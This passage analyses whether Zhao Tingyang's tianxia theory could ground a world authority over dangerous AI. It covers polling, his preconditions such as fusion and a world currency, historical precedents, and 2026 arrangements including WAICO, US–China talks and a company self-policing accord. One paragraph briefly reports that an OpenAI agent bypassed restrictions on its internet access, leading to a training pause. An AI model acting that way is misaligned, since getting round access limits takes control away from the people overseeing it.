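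The most detailed polling on policy covers only the United States. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. They chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative, including a ban and no regulation. The pollsters paired most options with the strongest objection to each and tried several wordings, which makes the result more convincing than one from a simple yes-or-no question. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. This result is less convincing because the institute campaigns for a ban and the phrase about missing safeguards makes it easy to agree.

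None of these polls could establish minxin by Zhao's standards, because they record opinions, which he thinks powerful groups can manufacture. But he cannot then rely on polls only when the public agrees with him. A fair test would put the same question to people in every region, describe what they would give up under a limit on AI, and offer a treaty and national laws as alternatives to a world institution. Pollsters could then ask again after people had heard from experts on both sides, to see whether their answers changed. Even if 75% of the world then chose the institution, about two billion people would not have chosen it, and they might include most of the population of a country that it needed to inspect.

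## Whether and how it could come into being

Zhao thinks governments could not yet create a tianxia system, even if most of the world wanted one. In his 2024 interview with the Russian journal, he said that such a system needs specific material conditions, not loud moral declarations, and that today's world lacks those conditions. It would have to wait for AI to develop and for an efficient new source of energy, such as controlled fusion. It would also need a single world currency, a single world tax rate and large changes in countries' political systems. Zhao and colleagues record that he had also listed the internet and quantum technology in Berlin.

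### The conditions Zhao names

Zhao says little about why each condition is necessary. He told Neuhäuser that the new technologies would change the whole world. He credits the idea of a world tax rate to the French economist Thomas Piketty, but thinks Piketty's rate is too high. The main political change he wants is smart democracy. He expects ideologies to fade, because conflict between them exhausts both sides without giving either a clear advantage, and he expects countries to combine the best parts of earlier systems.

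Leaving out the internet, which already exists, six conditions remain:

| Condition | Where it stands in late 2026 | Could one country achieve it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Improving quickly | Yes |
| Controlled fusion | Experiments, but no power station | Yes |
| Quantum technology | Working machines with few practical uses | Yes |
| World currency | None; the IMF's reserve asset is only for governments and official bodies | No |
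| World tax rate | None; many countries apply a 15% minimum to large companies, but American ones are largely exempt | No |
| Changed domestic politics | No country uses smart democracy | Only at home |

A single laboratory could produce the breakthrough in fusion, but a world currency requires governments to trust a common issuer. In 1992, after four decades of building shared institutions, European governments agreed to create the euro. When Greece later ran out of money, they still argued bitterly over who should pay. A world currency and a world tax rate are therefore more likely to result from a world institution than to come before it.

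It is also unclear why an authority over AI would need all six. Nuclear inspectors work in many countries without a world currency, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on chips and inspectors that already exist. Cheap fusion might give states less to fight over, but inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without it.

Zhao has a broader reason to expect the conditions to arrive eventually. He says the scale of politics has grown throughout history, from tribes to states, regions and the international system, and that it must become global. But political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because empires collapsed. Trade and technology spread across the world in the same period, so global problems do not automatically produce global government.

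### The timing problem

If the institution has to wait for AI to mature, the danger it is meant to prevent may arrive first. The other conditions make the delay longer, because all six must be in place. If each had an independent 80% chance of being in place by a certain year, the chance of having all six by then would be about 26%. In reality the conditions are connected, since advanced AI might speed up fusion research, though it would do less to make governments share a currency.

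The wait for fusion alone could be long. ITER, the largest international fusion project, does not plan to use its full fuel mix until 2039, and as an experiment it will not supply electricity. Some private companies promise fusion power sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then is late 2032. Altman has a commercial interest in optimism, and his forecast may be wrong, but Zhao's argument requires the institution to exist before superintelligence does, whenever that is.

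Zhao's definitions suggest one possible solution. He reserves "superintelligence" for self-conscious machines, so the AI that the institution has to wait for could be a powerful tool that is not self-conscious. There would then be a period in which AI was advanced enough to support a world institution but not yet able to threaten humanity. On his account this period might be long, because he doubts that self-consciousness would emerge without a deliberate effort to create it. But if a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, as Russell and Bostrom argue, the period could be very short or might never occur. Zhao's self-destruct mechanism would not delay the threat until the institution exists, because he needs the institution to make every developer install one.

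One could also read tianxia purely as an ideal by which to judge present arrangements. This fits much of what Zhao says, and the Asian Review of Books notes that he does not expect such a system soon and does not explain how to achieve it. Reading tianxia this way avoids the timing problem, since an ideal need not be achieved by any particular date, but it also means giving up the claim that tianxia can protect people from a danger that may arrive within decades.

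The most useful reading is that the six conditions apply only to the complete system. Governments could then create a limited authority over dangerous AI now and add the currency, the tax and the world ballot later. The interview does not rule this out, but Zhao does not propose it, and it fits poorly with his view that the world needs rebuilding rather than a new combination of old parts.

It would also require more respect for diplomacy than he shows. In the interview he said that diplomacy is sometimes the longest path between two points, and gave the example of crisis management strategies that only postpone crises. But if it will be decades before the institution can exist, postponing a disaster until then is extremely valuable.

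### Joining because membership pays

Zhao's account of how China grew suggests one way a world institution could form. As Roger Ames summarised it in Berlin, Chinese writing, the classic texts and a shared political theology drew the peoples around the central plains into a "whirlpool" that lasted until the end of the Qing dynasty. Each group had its own reasons to come closer, so nobody had to design the result.

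Zarrow thinks this history is far too rosy. He describes the whirlpool as a stag hunt that outsiders join because it is, in Zhao's words, "a huge, irresistible temptation". He objects that it is hard to think of any aggressor who cared more about acquiring culture than about material gain. If he is right, governments would join a world institution for AI mainly for chips, computing power or protection, and few would join for a shared philosophy.

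Zhao told Ames that Europe had missed two chances to become a whirlpool. In his view, Napoleon's France could have organised something like the European Union instead of fighting its neighbours, and Germany might have succeeded before the First World War if it had become democratic. He thinks today's EU is too weak to pull others in. That underrates the EU, since it and its predecessors have grown from six members to 27, and applicants have spent years changing their laws to qualify.

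The World Trade Organization is a larger precedent. China negotiated for 15 years before joining in 2001 and changed many of its laws to do so, because membership gave its exporters more secure access to foreign markets. Members also accepted binding judgments in trade disputes. But the United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Even an organisation that greatly benefits its members can lose its power to bind them if the strongest member stops cooperating.

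For this route to work with AI, a core group of countries would have to offer something that outsiders could not get elsewhere. A larger group could offer more. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country gains one unit from each other member of a club, through shared computing and warnings about dangerous systems, but loses 25 units by joining. It would gain 35 units overall by joining a club of 60 other countries, but only five if those countries were split equally between two rival clubs and it joined one of them.

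Because the United States and China already have the most advanced AI, they would gain less from joining than other countries would. They would also give up more. If a superpower gained half a unit of benefit from each other member but lost 100 units by joining, it would refuse even if all 192 other UN members belonged, because it would gain only 96. The route therefore works best for countries that depend on others for AI and least well for the United States and China, which the institution would most need to inspect. It could bring those two in only if they feared each other's AI, or their own, more than they valued their lead.

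### Growing out of shared networks

Several of Zhao's conditions, such as the internet and a digital currency, are networks. This suggests that countries might come to depend on shared systems before they create an authority to run them. The political scientist David Mitrany made a similar argument in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought governments would cooperate more easily on practical tasks, such as running railways, than on a world constitution, and that international agencies for these tasks could gradually make war harder.

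The European Coal and Steel Community is the best precedent. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries, which they needed for making weapons, under a common High Authority. It could give orders directly to companies and fine them if they disobeyed. The EU grew out of this arrangement. An agreement on AI might similarly put advanced chips and large data centres under a common authority. But the six countries were neighbours that relied on the United States for protection, and none was competing for world leadership.

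Networks can also acquire great power without becoming fair or independent. SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks worldwide. In 2012 it cut off Iranian banks under EU sanctions because European law required it to. A world register of AI chips could similarly give its host country a way to punish rivals. To become the basis of a tianxia system, the network would have to be one that both Washington and Beijing needed and neither could control.

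In late 2026 the two countries were moving away from this. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, and they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

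The American Commerce Department also tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips that week, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new limits cover foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own. If China succeeds, the two countries will share less of the hardware that a common authority might have worked through.

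### After a catastrophe

Zhao says in the interview that global crises, including the failure of worldwide financial systems, may force humanity to rethink how it organises the international system. He does not recommend waiting for one. But governments have often created international bodies after a disaster, and the record shows roughly what they might do after one caused by AI:

| Disaster | What governments agreed on | Time taken | What they withheld |
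|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | The United Nations | Founded as the war ended, after years of planning | Power over the five permanent members of the Security Council |
| Cuban missile crisis | A direct line between Washington and Moscow | Eight months | Any limit on weapons |
| Chernobyl | A duty to warn other countries of nuclear accidents | Five months | Power to close a dangerous reactor |
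| Covid-19 | A pandemic agreement | About five years | Power to order lockdowns or travel bans |

Governments acted fastest when they asked little of one another. The Chernobyl convention took five months because it required them to share news of accidents but left them in control of their reactors. Even after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, governments did not agree to the international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants that the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed. The United States put a version of the plan to the UN in June 1946, but the Soviet Union objected that it would have to accept inspection while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

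A catastrophe would therefore have to frighten the leading AI powers into accepting an institution with authority over them, but leave them able to build it. An AI system that shut down hospitals in several countries might be enough, if investigators could agree on the cause. If each government blamed the other's hackers, the same event could speed up the AI race. If the first serious accident wiped out humanity, there would be no chance to build the institution afterwards.

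Planning ahead matters. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted much of the UN's structure in 1944, so a plan was ready when the war ended. They also built the wartime balance of power into it, and the victors still have their vetoes. Governments that drafted an AI authority in the panic after a disaster would probably give most power to whichever countries then had the best AI, the kind of domination Zhao wants to avoid. He could do more to prevent this by drafting a constitution now than by waiting for fusion.

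### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

The UN came closest to including everyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and risks, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments, companies and researchers to discuss them. The panel can publish evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and the dialogue cannot pass laws.

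Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, with Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the countries that signed on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe lags behind").

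*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* ("Russia becomes a co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization"), a 2026 article on the Russian business site Klerk, says WAICO will help members exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI into industry and medicine. Its list of tasks does not include inspection or punishment. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. These requests suggest that members see WAICO mainly as a way to get AI rather than to restrain it.

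The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no member of the G7 or the EU was among the 29 original signatories. It argues that the organisation could still shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. That is plausible, because a country that trains its engineers on Chinese systems may also adopt Chinese technical standards. But influence over standards would not stop an American or Chinese company from building a dangerous model.

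China has invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* describes an article by the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, who wrote that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. American membership would make WAICO far more representative but would not give it new powers.

The direct talks between the United States and China matter more for dangerous AI, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed at the September meeting to create a channel for AI safety. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed a mechanism for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported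 in mid-November that it was not yet working and that officials still relied mostly on personal contact.

According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But he spoke first of "any military decisions" and later only of major military operations. Under the narrower promise, an army could still let AI choose targets in a small drone attack. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

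The Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Much seems to depend on their personal relationship. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as saying that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An institution, by contrast, has to keep working after its founders leave. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

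On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House to police their own AI development. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026).

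In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause the remaining training of its most capable models, and any testing or use that let them operate tools, after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

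These pauses show that a leading company can slow down without a world authority. But OpenAI decided when to stop and would decide when to resume, and its pause did not bind its competitors.

| Arrangement | Members | What it can do | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish assessments | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members, with companies and researchers | Hold discussions | Nobody |
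| WAICO | 38 founding states | Share technology, training and research | States that ratify, but with no reported limits on AI |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Exchange warnings, once the channel works | Both politically, neither legally |
| Pax Silica declaration | The United States and nine partners | Coordinate the protection of supply chains | No penalties reported |
| White House accord | Six companies and the White House | Arrange internal controls and outside audits | Nobody legally |
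| Laboratories' pauses | Each company separately | Stop that company's own work | Only the company, for as long as it chooses |

### How Chinese policy differs from tianxia

WAICO might look like the beginning of Zhao's plan, since China founded it, put "World" in its name and says that it should benefit all humanity. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking in Shanghai on 17 July, presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South. At the same event the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that every nation needs "a seat at the table". His remark resembles Zhao's principle that nobody is outside, but he was describing governments taking part as sovereign members.

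In *What Does Xi Jinping’s Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*, Warwick Powell reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, with laws, monitoring and early warnings to manage the risks. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with bodies such as the African Union. Powell calls the future he sees in the speech "Digital Westphalia", after the 1648 peace treaties that many textbooks treat as the origin of state sovereignty. In that future, states remain the main actors, control their own data and technology, and do not interfere in each other's affairs.

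Powell strongly favours Beijing and describes the American approach as "techno-colonialism", so he is a poor guide to which country treats others better. But his reading of China's position on sovereignty fits its official documents. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asks companies and governments to respect other countries' sovereignty when they supply AI, and opposes using AI to interfere in those countries' internal affairs. WAICO's founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, which bases the UN on the "sovereign equality" of its members.

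Zhao regards the Westphalian thinking that Powell admires in Chinese policy as an obstacle. In Berlin he named it as one of the old problems that hold Europe back. His world institution could send inspectors into a Chinese laboratory or order a Chinese company to stop training a model, and Beijing would have to obey. China's official proposals include no institution with powers like these.

The two also disagree about domestic politics. Under Zhao's smart democracy, every country would have to let its people vote, whereas under a policy of non-interference each government decides that for itself. Xi has warned against stretching the idea of national security, which The Business Times reads as a criticism of American policy. In that warning he likewise asks other states to stop obstructing China's development, but he does not ask them to join China in accepting a higher authority.

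The Chinese government is the one most likely to welcome the word "tianxia", but Zhao's theory would require it to give up some of the sovereignty it defends most firmly. This conflict counts against the charge that the theory is merely official policy in philosophical language, but it also leaves the theory without a powerful sponsor. The United States shows no more interest than China in a world sovereign, and most smaller states lack the power to create one without both countries.

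### Whether partial bodies would grow or take its place

International bodies can gain powers they did not start with. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, mainly to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries did not use its help to make weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections of all their nuclear material. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives its inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

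WAICO's present job of sharing technology resembles the agency's original job. If members came to depend on WAICO for computing power, it could supply only those that accepted safety inspections. The American and Chinese governments could also build on their talks. VOA reports that Bessent wanted the Shenzhen meeting to work out how the two governments would warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. Officials who regularly exchanged test results might later let each other's experts watch the tests, and then agree to halt any system that failed. Each step would give each side evidence about whether to trust the other with the next.

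But growth of this kind often stops before it reaches the strongest members. The nuclear agency began the wider inspections 40 years after its founding, and it still has no power to inspect the warheads of the countries that have the most. An AI body that grew the same way might inspect Indonesia and Kazakhstan thoroughly but have no access to the leading American and Chinese laboratories. It might also grow too slowly, since a company can train a new model in months.

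Partial bodies could instead make a world authority unnecessary. If the United States and China both limited dangerous training, inspected each other's largest data centres, and sold advanced chips only to countries that accepted the same rules, few developers elsewhere could build a frontier system. The two governments would have done most of what Zhao wants from a world institution, without a world constitution or any of his six conditions. His claim that only a tianxia system can manage the danger would be false, at least until chips became too cheap or widespread for the two governments to control. Other countries would be safer, but they would have good reason to resent having had no say in the arrangement.

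Weak bodies can also take the place of stronger ones without doing the same job. More than 60 countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, eventually joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy but had no means of enforcement. A government under pressure to act on AI could point to its membership of WAICO, or to its signature on a declaration, and do nothing more. Two organisations led by rival powers could also make a common authority harder to create, because each would acquire its own staff, technical standards and loyal members.

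An arrangement is moving towards a world authority if it can decide whether a member may train a system that the others consider too dangerous. As of late November 2026, every agreement between governments or companies still left that decision to the developer or its government.
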